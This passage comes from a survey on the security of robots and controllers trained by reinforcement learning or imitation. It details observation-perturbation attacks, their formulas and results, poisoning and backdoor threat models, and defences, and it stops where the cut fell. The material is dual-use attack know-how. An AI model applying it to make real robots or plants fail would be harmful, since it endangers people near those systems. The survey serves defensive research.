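# Security of autonomous agents trained by reinforcement learning and imitation

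## How learned agents work and where they can be attacked

A learned agent acts repeatedly in an environment, using behaviour it learned from rewards, demonstrations or simulated experience. It has no language model at its core, unlike the tool-calling language models that much recent writing calls "AI agents". Learned agents play games, keep four-legged robots on their feet and run parts of gas plants. The security of learned agents concerns how an attacker could copy them or make them fail, and what their builders can do in response.

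The field is young. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π\*s*, traced it to two reports from early 2017, one their own, and knew of only a few later papers. Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, counted more than 50 papers at first and 86 studies in the abstract of a later version.

Security overlaps with safe reinforcement learning, which tries to keep an agent from learning to break rules such as "never collide". Security also considers attackers who want to cause the collision. Behzadan and Munir point out that an attacker can force even a provably safe driving policy into a crash by tampering with its sensor input, since such a proof normally assumes the sensor readings are accurate.

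### The loop

A small wheeled robot might learn to cross an intersection by practising in a simulator. At each step, its camera and distance sensor produce an observation, and its policy, a neural network, maps that observation to an action, either to wait or to go. The simulator then computes where the robot and the cars end up and returns a number, the reward.

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, R, T, γ):

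- S is the set of states. One state fixes the robot's position, the position and speed of every car, and the colour of the lights.
- A is the set of actions.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

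The robot never has direct access to the true state. A parked van can hide a cyclist, and a distance sensor has noise. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a partially observable version of the model, which adds a set of observations X and a function O(x | s), the probability of observation x when the true state is s. This matters for security because an adversary who changes x can make the robot act on traffic that does not exist, without changing the real traffic.

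A policy π(a | x) gives the probability of each action for a given observation. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and training tries to make its expected value as large as possible. The value V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the agent follows its policy from there on. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same expectation for an agent that first takes action a, whatever its policy would have picked, and only then follows the policy. The two fit together in the Bellman equation:

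Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), where the sum is over all possible next states s′.

In an invented example, the robot gets +100 for reaching the far side, −100 for a collision and −1 for each step it waits, with γ = 0.9, and crossing takes a single step. On a clear road that will stay clear, going is worth 100 and waiting is worth −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89. If a car is about to pass and the road will be clear afterwards, waiting is still worth 89, but going is worth −100. The wrong action therefore loses 11 points on the clear road and 189 points in front of the car, so an adversary who can interfere only once would do so when a car is about to pass.

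### Four ways to train a policy

In online reinforcement learning, the agent gathers its own experience while it learns. The robot attempts thousands of crossings, and each step yields a record of state, action, reward and next state. Value-based methods train a network to predict Q by moving its estimate for (s, a) towards the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over the next actions a′. The best-known of these methods, the deep Q-network (DQN), stores past records in a replay memory and trains on random batches from it, because consecutive records are too similar. It also takes random actions some of the time, less often as training goes on, to find out what untried actions do. Policy-based methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjust the policy's weights directly, without first learning Q, to make actions that led to high returns more likely. Wu, Wang and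 colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider value-based methods generally stronger when there are few possible actions and policy-based methods better suited to continuous actions such as motor torques.

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed log, without interacting with the environment. The log might hold a year of crossings by other robots, good and bad, each with its rewards. Training still aims for a high return, so the new policy can in principle do better than the robots that produced the log. Training from a log also avoids putting a half-trained robot in traffic. However, the agent cannot test actions that are missing from the log, and its estimates for them may be badly wrong.

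Behaviour cloning uses no reward. A person steers the robot by remote control, a recorder stores pairs of observation and action, and ordinary supervised training makes the recorded action the most probable one for each observation. The clone also picks up the person's bad habits. In practice, developers combine cloning with reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method for walking robots in which a "teacher" policy first learns with terrain information that no real sensor could supply, and a "student" policy then learns to do the same from realistic sensor input. Other groups train a separate policy for each skill and then clone them all into one network.

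World-model agents learn a predictor of the environment, in effect their own approximation of T and R. The robot can then try out "go" and "wait" inside the predictor before it moves, or practise there instead of in the simulator. Wu and colleagues say model-based methods need less experience, while Demontis and colleagues list higher sample complexity among their drawbacks. Demontis and colleagues also found very few attacks on agents that model their environment and none on agents built around a world model. They expect poisoned training data to damage world-model agents more than other model-based agents. This is still a guess, but a plausible one, because an error in the predictor would affect every plan the agent makes with it.

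Whichever method engineers choose, they usually train a robot largely in simulation. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains that programmers now simulate the situations of interest and write a reward function, and that the resulting controller is a set of network parameters with no human-readable source code. A security reviewer therefore cannot check the controller's logic line by line.

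The simulator also differs from the real world, which roboticists call the reality gap. Tang and colleagues list the standard remedies, which include fitting the simulated motors to data from real ones, adding sensor noise, and randomly varying the physical parameters so that the policy cannot rely on any one setting. Random variation prepares a policy for conditions that arise by chance, but an adversary is a harder test because it searches for the particular variation that training missed.

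### Where learned agents are in use

Tang and colleagues grade published robot results on six levels. Level 0 means simulation only, Levels 1 and 2 the laboratory, Levels 3 and 4 real working conditions, and Level 5 a commercial product. The scale is useful because companies tend to blur these distinctions in their announcements.

Walking is the clearest case of Level 5. ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics have all reported using reinforcement learning in the controllers of their four-legged robots, which are meant for industrial inspection, last-mile delivery and rescue work. Boston Dynamics says its Spot robots have covered over 250,000 km in total, and that customers use them in factories, arctic mines and a nuclear plant under decommissioning. In a later retrospective, the company also credits reinforcement learning with everyday reliability improvements. Locomotion policies generally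 follow navigation commands from elsewhere, so an attack on such a policy would more likely trip the robot than send it to the wrong place.

The other solid example is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced in October that several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents directly control acid gas removal there. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the engineers trained the agents in a simulator of the plant, checked their reliability, and then connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions stayed in force. Cook (2025) reports savings of 10–15% in amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases) and steam, and about 5% in power. These figures seem to come from the companies themselves, and a detailed evaluation was still under way.

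It remains unclear how much of any commercial car's driving comes from reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues judged in 2024 that reinforcement learning for urban driving had not got beyond simulation and strictly confined field tests, but Demontis and colleagues write that Waymo and Tesla use it in their cars. Tang and colleagues' judgement deserves more weight because it rests on a review of published experiments, while the claim about Waymo and Tesla is a remark in an introduction with a single reference. However, companies may well use methods that they do not publish.

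Much robotics work is still at the pilot or research stage. Evertiq's *Foxconn pilots ABB–NVIDIA AI robotics platform for electronics assembly* (2026) describes a pilot in which robots train on synthetic data before they reach the production line, but it names no learning method, so the pilot may or may not involve reinforcement learning. In March 2025 the RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, used learned policies to get Spot to run at 5.2 m/s, over three times its default top speed. This work and the institute's joint project with Boston Dynamics on the humanoid Atlas are research, not products that customers can buy. The partners on the Atlas project name the transfer from simulation to hardware as one of the hardest problems. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a post on the blog of the chip maker NVIDIA, describes simulation training moving on from walking to finer work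 such as aligning gears and connecting cables.

Sereact (2026) announced a warehouse robot for Zalando's returned parcels. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and language and outputs movements. The language component puts the robot outside the definition of a learned agent used here, or at least on the edge of it. Its training loop is still relevant because the robots' recorded episodes are used to train the next version of the policy.

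### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the adversary wants, what they know, what they can tamper with, and when they can do so. The agent under attack is called the victim.

An adversary's simplest aim is to lower the agent's return, for example by making a robot crash or wait at the kerb all day. A more demanding adversary wants the agent to take a chosen action at a chosen moment, such as "go" as a lorry arrives, or a series of actions that ends in a chosen place. An adversary with access to training can try to make the agent learn a chosen policy. Demontis and colleagues give the example of a car whose corrupted rewards teach it to drive on the left in a country that drives on the right. A backdoor is a narrower version of this, in which hidden behaviour stays inactive until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the observations. An adversary may also want a copy of the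 policy, either to save the cost of training one or to practise attacks on it in private. Research has covered these aims very unevenly. Of the fifty or so attacks that Demontis and colleagues tabulate, about two thirds target an agent that has finished training, and only one steals a policy.

Adversaries differ in how much they know about the agent. With white-box access, the adversary knows the network's weights and can calculate which change to an observation will alter the action. With grey-box access, they can query the network but not read its weights, and with black-box access they only see how the agent behaves. These definitions can vary between papers; Demontis and colleagues, for example, use grey-box for any partial knowledge. Behzadan and Munir also distinguish knowledge of the environment from knowledge of the agent. An adversary who knows the timing of the traffic lights can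 plan several steps ahead even if they know nothing about the network.

Keeping an agent's weights secret gives only limited protection. In Behzadan and Munir's early experiments, the attacker trained a second DQN in the same environment, with the victim's reward function, and calculated perturbations on that substitute. More than 70% of them also worked on the victim. Real attackers rarely know the reward function exactly, but the attack did not require access to the internals of the victim's network.

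An adversary's access depends on the channel, so the table covers each channel of the loop separately. The rows on the environment, observations, actions, rewards and experience memory follow the attack surface that Behzadan and Munir described. The other rows cover attack routes that have become more prominent since.

| Channel | At the intersection | Access required | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | A moved traffic cone, a sticker on a sign | Physical presence at the scene; no access to the robot | Operation, and any training on real roads |
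| Other agents | A car whose movements confuse the victim | Control of one participant in the traffic | Operation, and training in shared environments |
| Observations | A laser aimed at the camera; altered image frames | Line of sight to the sensor, or write access to its data link | Training and operation |
| Actions | "Wait" becomes "go" on the way to the motors | Write access to the motor controller or its connection | Training and operation |
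| Rewards | A false position reading that earns a reward for the wrong route | Write access to the reward signal, or influence over a sensor that feeds it | Training |
| Experience memory | Forged or edited records of past crossings | Write access to the training machine's storage | Training |
| Simulator | Simulated traffic that reacts oddly to one particular pattern | Control of the simulator's code, for instance as its supplier | Training |
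| Demonstrations | Recorded crossings with the wrong action attached | A chance to contribute to the dataset or edit it | Training |
| Stored policy | A copy of the robot's behaviour; altered weights | Observation or queries for an imitation; read access for an exact copy; write access for changes | After training |

An attack on one channel can also corrupt another. Behzadan and Munir describe a car whose reward depends on its distance to the destination, as measured by satellite positioning. Someone who transmits false positioning signals from the roadside corrupts the reward without breaking into a computer. Tampering with actions during training similarly corrupts the experience memory, which records each result under the action the agent chose rather than the one the motors carried out.

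The simulator is hard to dismiss as an attack channel, even though attacking it requires inside access, because many developers get theirs from another company. The attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) carried over from simulation to hazardous behaviour on real robotic hardware. For some products, it may be fair to dismiss the other channels that require inside access.

A fair comparison of attacks also needs a perturbation budget, which limits how much the adversary may change. Behzadan and Munir give two typical forms, a maximum number of altered pixels per step and a maximum frequency of altered frames. Attacks that need only a few pixels in occasional frames are more serious than those that must alter every pixel of every frame, since the latter show little about the risk to a robot on a street.

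Interference during training is called poisoning, while an attack during operation leaves the policy unchanged and manipulates the situations it encounters. The two can overlap when a policy is updated after deployment. Demontis and colleagues note that car makers may update a mature policy periodically, and in the loop that Sereact describes, a robot's mistake can lead to a tested update within days. Whoever decides what lands on the returns table therefore has some influence, probably slight, over the next policy. Sereact scores each new policy on held-out cases before it reaches the robots, which would catch a general decline in quality but might not catch a change confined to one rare kind of parcel.

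### What differs from attacking an image classifier

Most of the attack techniques come from earlier work on image classifiers, where a small, calculated change to a picture makes the network give the wrong label. The value network of a DQN is structurally similar to a classifier, with actions in place of labels, which is why Behzadan and Munir expected it to have the same weakness. Unlike a classifier, which handles each picture separately, an agent has to act in situations that its earlier actions helped produce.

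An error affects the states an agent encounters later. If the robot rolls half a metre too far, its next observation comes from the middle of the lane, where it may have had little practice, and it may make more mistakes without further interference from the adversary. But a policy that has learned to back up can undo a single bad step. The share of wrong actions, a natural measure for a classifier, is therefore a poor measure of harm. The loss in return is a better measure, and the number of collisions is better than both.

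The adversary can also choose when to interfere. Behzadan and Munir summarise experiments by Lin and colleagues on agents that play five Atari video games. The attack altered the observation only in states where the agent's preference for its best action over its worst exceeded a threshold. Altering 25% of the observations did as much damage as altering all of them. This fits the invented numbers above, where a mistake lost the agent 11 points on the clear road and 189 in front of the car. Such selective timing also undermines an alarm that looks for constant interference, because three quarters of the frames are unaltered.

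A classifier learns from a fixed collection of pictures, so a defender can look for a shift in that collection as a sign of poisoning. A reinforcement learner's own actions shape its training data, so the data shift even without an attack. Early on the robot mostly records collisions at the kerb, later mostly successful crossings, and random exploration adds odd episodes throughout. Behzadan and Munir conclude that defences against poisoning have to work on different principles here. They also note that many trained policies in operation keep some randomness in their actions, which makes it hard to attribute a strange move to an attacker. Delayed rewards add to this difficulty. In chess, for example, the reward may come only at the end of the game, long after the corrupted move.

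Some of the differences make attacks harder. A moving robot produces new observations many times a second, so a perturbation that takes a second to calculate arrives after the scene has changed. Demontis and colleagues cite work by Tekgul and colleagues that raises this objection to earlier attacks. An attacker cannot prepare a separate perturbation for every possible state, and computing one on the spot takes too long. Tekgul and colleagues instead use a universal perturbation, a single pattern calculated in advance that works across many different states.

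## Changing what the agent observes and what its actions do

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration of attacks on observations. Huang and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games with three algorithms, then slightly altered every frame before the policy received it. In many cases the score fell by half or more, even though no pixel changed by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Later attacks do far more damage, but most still build on the calculation that Huang and colleagues used.

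### The gradient-sign attack

The adversary needs to know how each input number affects the policy's preference for its chosen action. Huang and colleagues measure this with a loss, J(x) = −log π(a* | x), where x is the observation and a* is the action the policy prefers before any tampering. The loss is near 0 when the policy is almost certain of a*, and it rises as that probability falls. The gradient ∇J(x) contains one slope gᵢ for each input number, the rate at which the loss rises when that number rises. For a small perturbation η,

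J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + Σ gᵢηᵢ.

If the budget allows a change of at most ε to each number, every term of the sum is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇J(x)).

A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a tiny change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore use a softmax to convert the Q-values into probabilities proportional to e^Q, but only to calculate the attack. The agent itself chooses actions as before.

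Suppose the robot at the intersection follows a linear policy and goes if the weighted sum of its three sensor readings is positive. With weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and readings (1, 1, 1), the sum is 0.4, so the robot goes. To make it wait, the adversary lowers the first and third readings and raises the second, each by ε. The sum falls by ε × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = ε, so changing each reading by just over 0.4 is enough to make the robot wait. With ε = 0.41, the readings become (0.59, 1.41, 0.59) and the sum is −0.01.

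Image-based agents are easier to attack than agents with few inputs. The Atari policies receive four images of 84 × 84 pixels at a time, or 28,224 numbers. In a linear policy with that many inputs, all near 1, and weights of size 0.01 with random signs, the contributions mostly cancel, and the sum is typically around 0.01 × √28,224 = 1.68. An adversary who changes each input by ε can choose the sign that does the most harm, so the changes add up and shift the sum by 282ε. An ε of about 0.006, or one and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image, is enough to flip the action. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel and shift the sum by only about 0.01. In this example, the change required per input is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs.

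Real policies are not linear, but Huang and colleagues note that deep networks often behave almost linearly over large regions. They also tried a budget that limits the total change, which lets the adversary concentrate it on a few pixels. For the same ε, this budget did the most damage. In Pong, the best such perturbation added a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations calculated on a different policy for the same game also worked, though less well, even when that policy came from a different training algorithm.

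Many controllers have far fewer inputs than an Atari agent. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tests lunar lander agents that receive 8 numbers and highway driving agents that receive 25. The argument from dimension is much weaker for such agents, but stronger attacks can still defeat them.

### Better perturbations and better timing

The gradient-sign method uses only the gradient at the original observation, which may change a short distance away. Projected gradient descent instead takes several smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and clipping the result to stay within the budget. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, ran ten such steps per frame against DQN agents, with a budget of a single brightness step (1/255). The score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21,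 the worst, in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway.

The timed attack described earlier, which matched constant interference while altering a quarter of the frames, comes from Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. An episode of L steps offers 2^L possible choices of when to interfere, too many to search, so they use a shortcut. They calculate

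c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s),

and attack only when this gap in probability reaches a threshold β. The perturbation then pushes the agent towards its least preferred action.

For a DQN, the gap again comes from a softmax, this time of Q/T, where the temperature T controls how sharply the probabilities differ. Lin and colleagues set T to 1, which would not work everywhere. In the earlier intersection example, the wrong action lost 11 points on a clear road and 189 in front of a car. With T = 1, c is almost exactly 1 in both cases, so no useful threshold could separate them. With T = 100, the values are about 0.05 and 0.74.

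Lin and colleagues also tested an "enchanting attack", which tries to lead an agent to a chosen state. A video-prediction network forecasts the frame that a series of actions would lead to. A planner samples 2,000 series, keeps the 400 predicted to end closest to the target, and samples again around those. The adversary perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first planned action, then observes the result and plans again. In three of the five games, over 70% of attempts reached targets up to 40 steps away. The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where random enemies made the predictions less accurate. The targets were all states that random actions had reached, so these results do not show that the attack could bring about a rare and disastrous state.

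A strong preference is only a rough guide to harm. Many training methods also produce a critic, a network that estimates Q or V. An adversary can use a Q-critic to search for the false observation ŝ that leads the agent to take the action with the lowest value in the true state s. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier version of this attack evaluated the action in the false state instead, and that correcting this mistake made the attack more successful. PPO's critic estimates only V. A low V(ŝ) means that ŝ would be a bad state to be in, but the action the agent takes in response may be harmless in the true state. For example, a false image of an approaching car has a lower value than an empty road, but it only makes the robot wait.

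They therefore proposed two attacks that do not use the victim's critic. The maximal action difference attack (MAD) searches for the observation that changes the action probabilities most. The robust Sarsa attack trains a new Q-network on recorded runs of the finished policy. Training penalises value estimates that jump when the action changes slightly, because such jumps would send the attack's search in useless directions. The table shows average returns for PPO agents controlling simulated bodies, with budgets of 0.05 to 0.075 on normalised sensor readings.

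| Body | No attack | Random noise | Critic attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

The two-legged walker would have looked robust if it had been tested with only the first three attacks. It was vulnerable even though it has only 17 inputs.

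### The strongest attacker against a fixed policy

All these attacks choose their perturbations by rules of thumb. To define the best possible attack, Zhang and colleagues extended the usual model to a state-adversarial Markov decision process, (S, A, B, R, T, γ). For each true state s, B(s) is the set of observations that the adversary may show the agent in place of s, such as everything within ε of s. The adversary is a function ν that picks one observation, ν(s), from this set. The agent chooses its action from the false observation, with probabilities π(a | ν(s)), but the next state depends on the true state, with probabilities T(s′ | s, a). In the partially observable model, by contrast, no adversary chooses the sensor errors.

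For a fixed policy, the value of a state under the strongest adversary obeys a Bellman equation with a minimum in it:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) · [R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)].

Finding this adversary is a reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary sees the state, its action is the choice of ŝ, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent's policy does not change, so the adversary can treat it as part of the environment. A choice of ŝ then leads to state s′ with probability Σ π(a | ŝ) · T(s′ | s, a), and an ordinary learning algorithm can search for the choices that maximize the adversary's return.

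An adversary who plans this way can do more harm at the intersection. Suppose the road is clear now, a car will pass at the next step, and the road will then be clear again. Without interference, going now is worth 100 and waiting is worth −1 + 0.9 × 89 = 79.1. Showing the robot a false image of a car seems to lower its return by only about 21, so an adversary who attacks only when the stakes are high might not attack here. But if the adversary shows a car now and an empty road at the next step, the robot waits and then drives into the real car, for a return of −1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −91. The robot's Q-values don't reflect this danger because they are calculated as if nobody will interfere again.

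*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea into a practical attack, which later papers call SA-RL. The attack uses a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train a second network against a fixed victim. This network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation. In two simulated running tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah, the robust Sarsa attack left the agents nearly motionless, with less than a tenth of their normal return. The learned attacker made them run backwards, which gave them a large negative return.

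SA-RL does not need the victim's gradients, so grey-box access is enough. The adversary does have to run the victim through many episodes with false observations and know the reward at each step. This is easy when the victim is a simulated cheetah, but to attack a robot on a street, the adversary would probably need a simulator and a copy of the policy.

The same paper shows that an agent can be vulnerable even without a neural network. In its example, an agent crosses a grid to a target using an exact table of the best actions. If the adversary can report a neighbouring square instead of the true one, it can repeatedly drive the agent into a trap. A smoother network would not remove this weakness, because neighbouring squares can require quite different actions.

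Learning to choose tens of thousands of pixel changes at every step is slow. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), which splits the task between a "director" and an "actor". The director learns by reinforcement learning and chooses only the direction in which the victim's action probabilities should move, for instance away from "wait" and towards "go". The actor, which does not use reinforcement learning, then finds an observation within the budget that moves the probabilities that way. In an Atari game, the director chooses a handful of numbers instead of 28,224. According to the paper, PA-AD can still represent the strongest attack and is generally more efficient than SA-RL. However, if the actor uses the victim's gradients for its search, PA-AD requires access to the victim that SA-RL does not.

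### Changing actions and dynamics

An adversary can also interfere after the policy has chosen an action, without changing the observations. In an attack on actions, the agent picks action a, but the motors carry out a nearby action a′, so the next state is drawn from T(s′ | s, a′). In an attack on the dynamics, the adversary changes T within some set of possibilities, for example by adding weight to the robot's back or making the floor slippery. Researchers call the model with worst-case dynamics a robust Markov decision process. Zhang and colleagues cite Pinto and colleagues, who trained an agent together with an opponent that acts directly on the environment, to prepare the agent for changes in mass, length or friction.

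These attacks still let the agent see the true state. A robot with weakened motors can observe that it is falling behind and push harder, whereas a robot with a false position reading may correct in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues formalise the difference. If the adversary's behaviour is fixed and it acts on the environment, the agent still faces an ordinary Markov decision process. If the adversary falsifies observations, the agent's problem becomes partially observable and harder to solve, though past observations may help. A hard enough push will still topple a robot with accurate sensors.

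### Attacks on world-model agents

The Atari policies above react to the last four frames. DreamerV3, a world-model agent, instead keeps an internal "latent state" and updates it with every new image. Its policy network uses this state to choose actions, and a critic estimates the state's value.

In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3 with white-box access and a perturbation budget of 24/255 per pixel. Projected gradient descent on each frame had comparatively little effect. They attribute this to the latent state, which dilutes perturbations that change quickly between frames. Their own attack collects 600 perturbations in advance that lower the critic's estimate, then extracts the 32 image patterns that account for most of them. During an episode, it searches only combinations of these patterns and blends each result with the previous one, so the perturbation changes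 slowly.

The return fell by 26% on a walking task (from 952 to 704), by 86% in Pong (from 21 to 3) and by 30% in the survival game Crafter (from 10.1 to 7.1). In Crafter, a single fixed pattern lowered the return just as much. Each average comes from only five episodes, and the attack began at step 200, after the agent had already earned some of its return.

A score of 3 in Pong means the agent still outscored its opponent on average. The earlier DQN agents lost every point under a perturbation one twenty-fourth as large. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but they offer some evidence that memory makes an agent harder to fool. CIVA also did better than PA-AD, which lowered the walking return by 17%. That result is weak evidence about PA-AD itself, because the appendix describes the version tested as a single network that outputs perturbations directly, with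 no division between director and actor.

A different group, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, compared attacks on five targets within four Dreamer-style agents, over 20 simulated control tasks:

| What the attack tries to do | Combinations of agent and task where it was strongest (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Lower the critic's estimate | 32 |
| Make the actions more random | 28 |
| Push the action probabilities away from normal | 12 |
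| Push the latent state away from its normal course | 4 |
| Make the latent state disagree with the world model's prediction | 4 |

Even the attack on the world model's prediction did much more damage than random noise. The benchmark averages performance over a range of budgets, with a maximum score of 1. On the ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which include walking and balancing, the original Dreamer scored 0.80 under random noise and 0.40 under this attack. On robot-arm tasks, it scored 0.92 and 0.55.

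In a trained Dreamer agent, the policy network chooses actions from a latent state that it shares with the critic. A false image that lowers the critic's estimate can therefore cause harm only by corrupting that latent state and so changing the action. The critic helps the adversary find the changes that matter in the long run. The experiments in CIVA fit this reading. When Wang and colleagues replaced the critic with the agent's prediction of its immediate reward, the walking return fell by only 5%. With 32 random patterns, it fell by 7%.

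The benchmark also varied the timing of attacks. Attacks on the first half of an episode generally did more damage than attacks on the second half. Zhang and colleagues think this is because errors linger in the latent state. They may be right, but a walker that falls early also has more time left to lose reward. Attacks did considerably less damage when there were regular gaps between attacked frames. On four tasks, the original Dreamer scored 0.59 when the attack on the world model's prediction altered every frame, 0.80 when it altered every second frame and 0.95 when it altered every fourth, which is close to the result for random noise. Lin and colleagues did as much damage by attacking a quarter of the frames as by attacking all of them, but they picked the critical ones. The benchmark's schedule ignored what was happening in the task, so these agents may still be vulnerable to a few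 well-timed perturbations.

### Would an attacker need any of this?

The main objection to this research is that an adversary who can edit sensor data has simpler options. They could black out the camera or, as a lorry approaches, replace the video with a recording of an empty road. Neither attack requires computing gradients, and the recording should work on any policy that drives correctly on an empty road. Zhang and colleagues restrict the adversary to B(s), a set of permitted observations for each state s, because unlimited changes can make the problem trivial, but an intruder on the robot's data link has no reason to respect that restriction.

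One reply is that small perturbations also represent ordinary sensor errors. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that hits a wall because its satellite position is slightly wrong. If no error within the budget can cause the crash, natural errors of that size cannot cause it either. This is a good reason to study the worst case, but it concerns reliability more than security. Random errors also do much less harm than deliberately chosen ones. In the table above, random noise reduced the hopper's return by 8%, while the robust Sarsa attack reduced it by 75%.

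Some adversaries can influence a sensor without controlling it. Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy, but they inferred this from experiments on image classifiers and did not test it. Their most striking result, which used a change of 0.001, does not support the suggestion, because a change that small disappears when a computer stores the image with the usual 8 bits per pixel. The adversary would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software after that conversion. The fake ball in Pong is closer to something that paint or a projector could produce. Printed patches that mislead robot arms, which a later section covers, are better evidence for physical attacks.

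The best security argument for slightly altering the live image, rather than replacing it, is that the attack is harder to detect. Lin and colleagues limit the number of altered frames to avoid detection. A simple program can recognise a black frame and stop the robot, and a replayed recording may contradict the wheel sensors. A slightly altered live image still shows the real scene, so it agrees with the other sensors. This only helps the adversary if a person or program checks the input. On an unmonitored data link, replaying a recording is the better attack. Wang and colleagues measure how much their perturbation flickers and how closely the altered image resembles the original, but they do not test it against a detector. Neither CIVA nor ARB4WM compares its attacks with a replayed recording, so it is unclear how much an intruder would gain from the extra work of altering the live image.

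## Training and certifying policies against changed observations

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues defined the strongest attacker against a fixed policy and, in the same paper, proposed a defence. A false observation does harm only if it changes what the agent does, so they trained policies to keep their actions steady under small input changes. Other researchers have since trained agents against learned attackers or proved lower bounds on the return under attack. These defences often help in simulation, but many reduce performance when there is no attack, and their measured benefit depends heavily on which attacks are tested.

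### Penalising changes of action

The defence of Zhang and colleagues, which later papers call SA-Reg, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_RL + κ · (average over visited states s of max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))).

Here B(s) is again the set of observations the attacker may show in state s, D measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are, and κ is the weight of the penalty. If some permitted observation lowers the probability of "wait" from 0.9 to 0.2, training penalizes that difference even without an attack.

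Training requires the worst ŝ for each state, or at least a limit on how bad it can be. A gradient search finds a bad observation but may miss the worst one. Interval bounds give a limit that no permitted observation can exceed. The earlier linear policy had weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and a weighted sum of 0.4, so changing each reading by up to ε keeps the sum between 0.4 − ε and 0.4 + ε. For a deep network, a program computes such intervals layer by layer. They are wider than necessary because the calculation assumes every unit can take its worst value at once, even if no single input could cause that.

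The justification for the penalty is a bound on the lost return. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected a constant in the original version and obtained

J(π) − J(π under the strongest attack) ≤ 2R_max / (1 − γ)² · (average of D_TV),

where J is the expected return, R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, and D_TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that an attack can cause for any set of actions. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the constant is 20,000. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so the bound is informative only if the average distance is below 0.01. It gives a reason to make actions steadier, but rarely a usable guarantee.

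The same paper derives similar bounds for two other training methods, Radial and WocaR-RL (described below). Radial calculates the loss as if an attacker had made every better-than-average action as unlikely as possible and every worse-than-average action as likely as possible. The SA-Reg penalty appears in both bounds, which may explain why both methods work better when combined with it. Andam and colleagues also replace the fixed weight κ with a constraint on the worst-case return. Training raises the weight while the policy violates the constraint and lowers it once the policy satisfies the constraint. In one version, the worst-case return must not fall from one policy update to the next. Automatic adjustment spares developers a search for the right weight, but training can check the constraint only through estimates based on the same kind of bound.

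The network's architecture can also limit how much its output changes. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) bases its method, SortRL, on a network called SortNet. SortNet is 1-Lipschitz, which here means that no action score can change by more than the largest change in any input. Each unit adds learned offsets to its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them by size and forms a sum with fixed weights that add up to at most 1. None of these steps can enlarge the largest change. An attacker who changes each input by at most ε therefore cannot change the chosen action if its score exceeds the next best by more than 2ε. For example, if "wait" scores 0.5 and "go" scores 0.3, changing every reading by less than 0.1 cannot make "go" the higher score. In training, an ordinary network first learns the task, and SortNet then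 learns to copy its actions while scoring them well above the alternatives.

The top-scoring action cannot have a wide lead everywhere. If sensor readings vary continuously between a situation that calls for "wait" and one that calls for "go", the scores for the two actions must be equal somewhere in between, and near that point a tiny perturbation still flips the action.

### Training against the worst case

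Steadier actions are of limited use to an agent that has moved into a place where a single mistake is disastrous. Adversarial training lets the agent experience attacks and learn to avoid such places. Pinto and colleagues did this with an opponent that pushes the simulated body (robust adversarial reinforcement learning). For false observations, Zhang and colleagues introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) in their 2021 paper:

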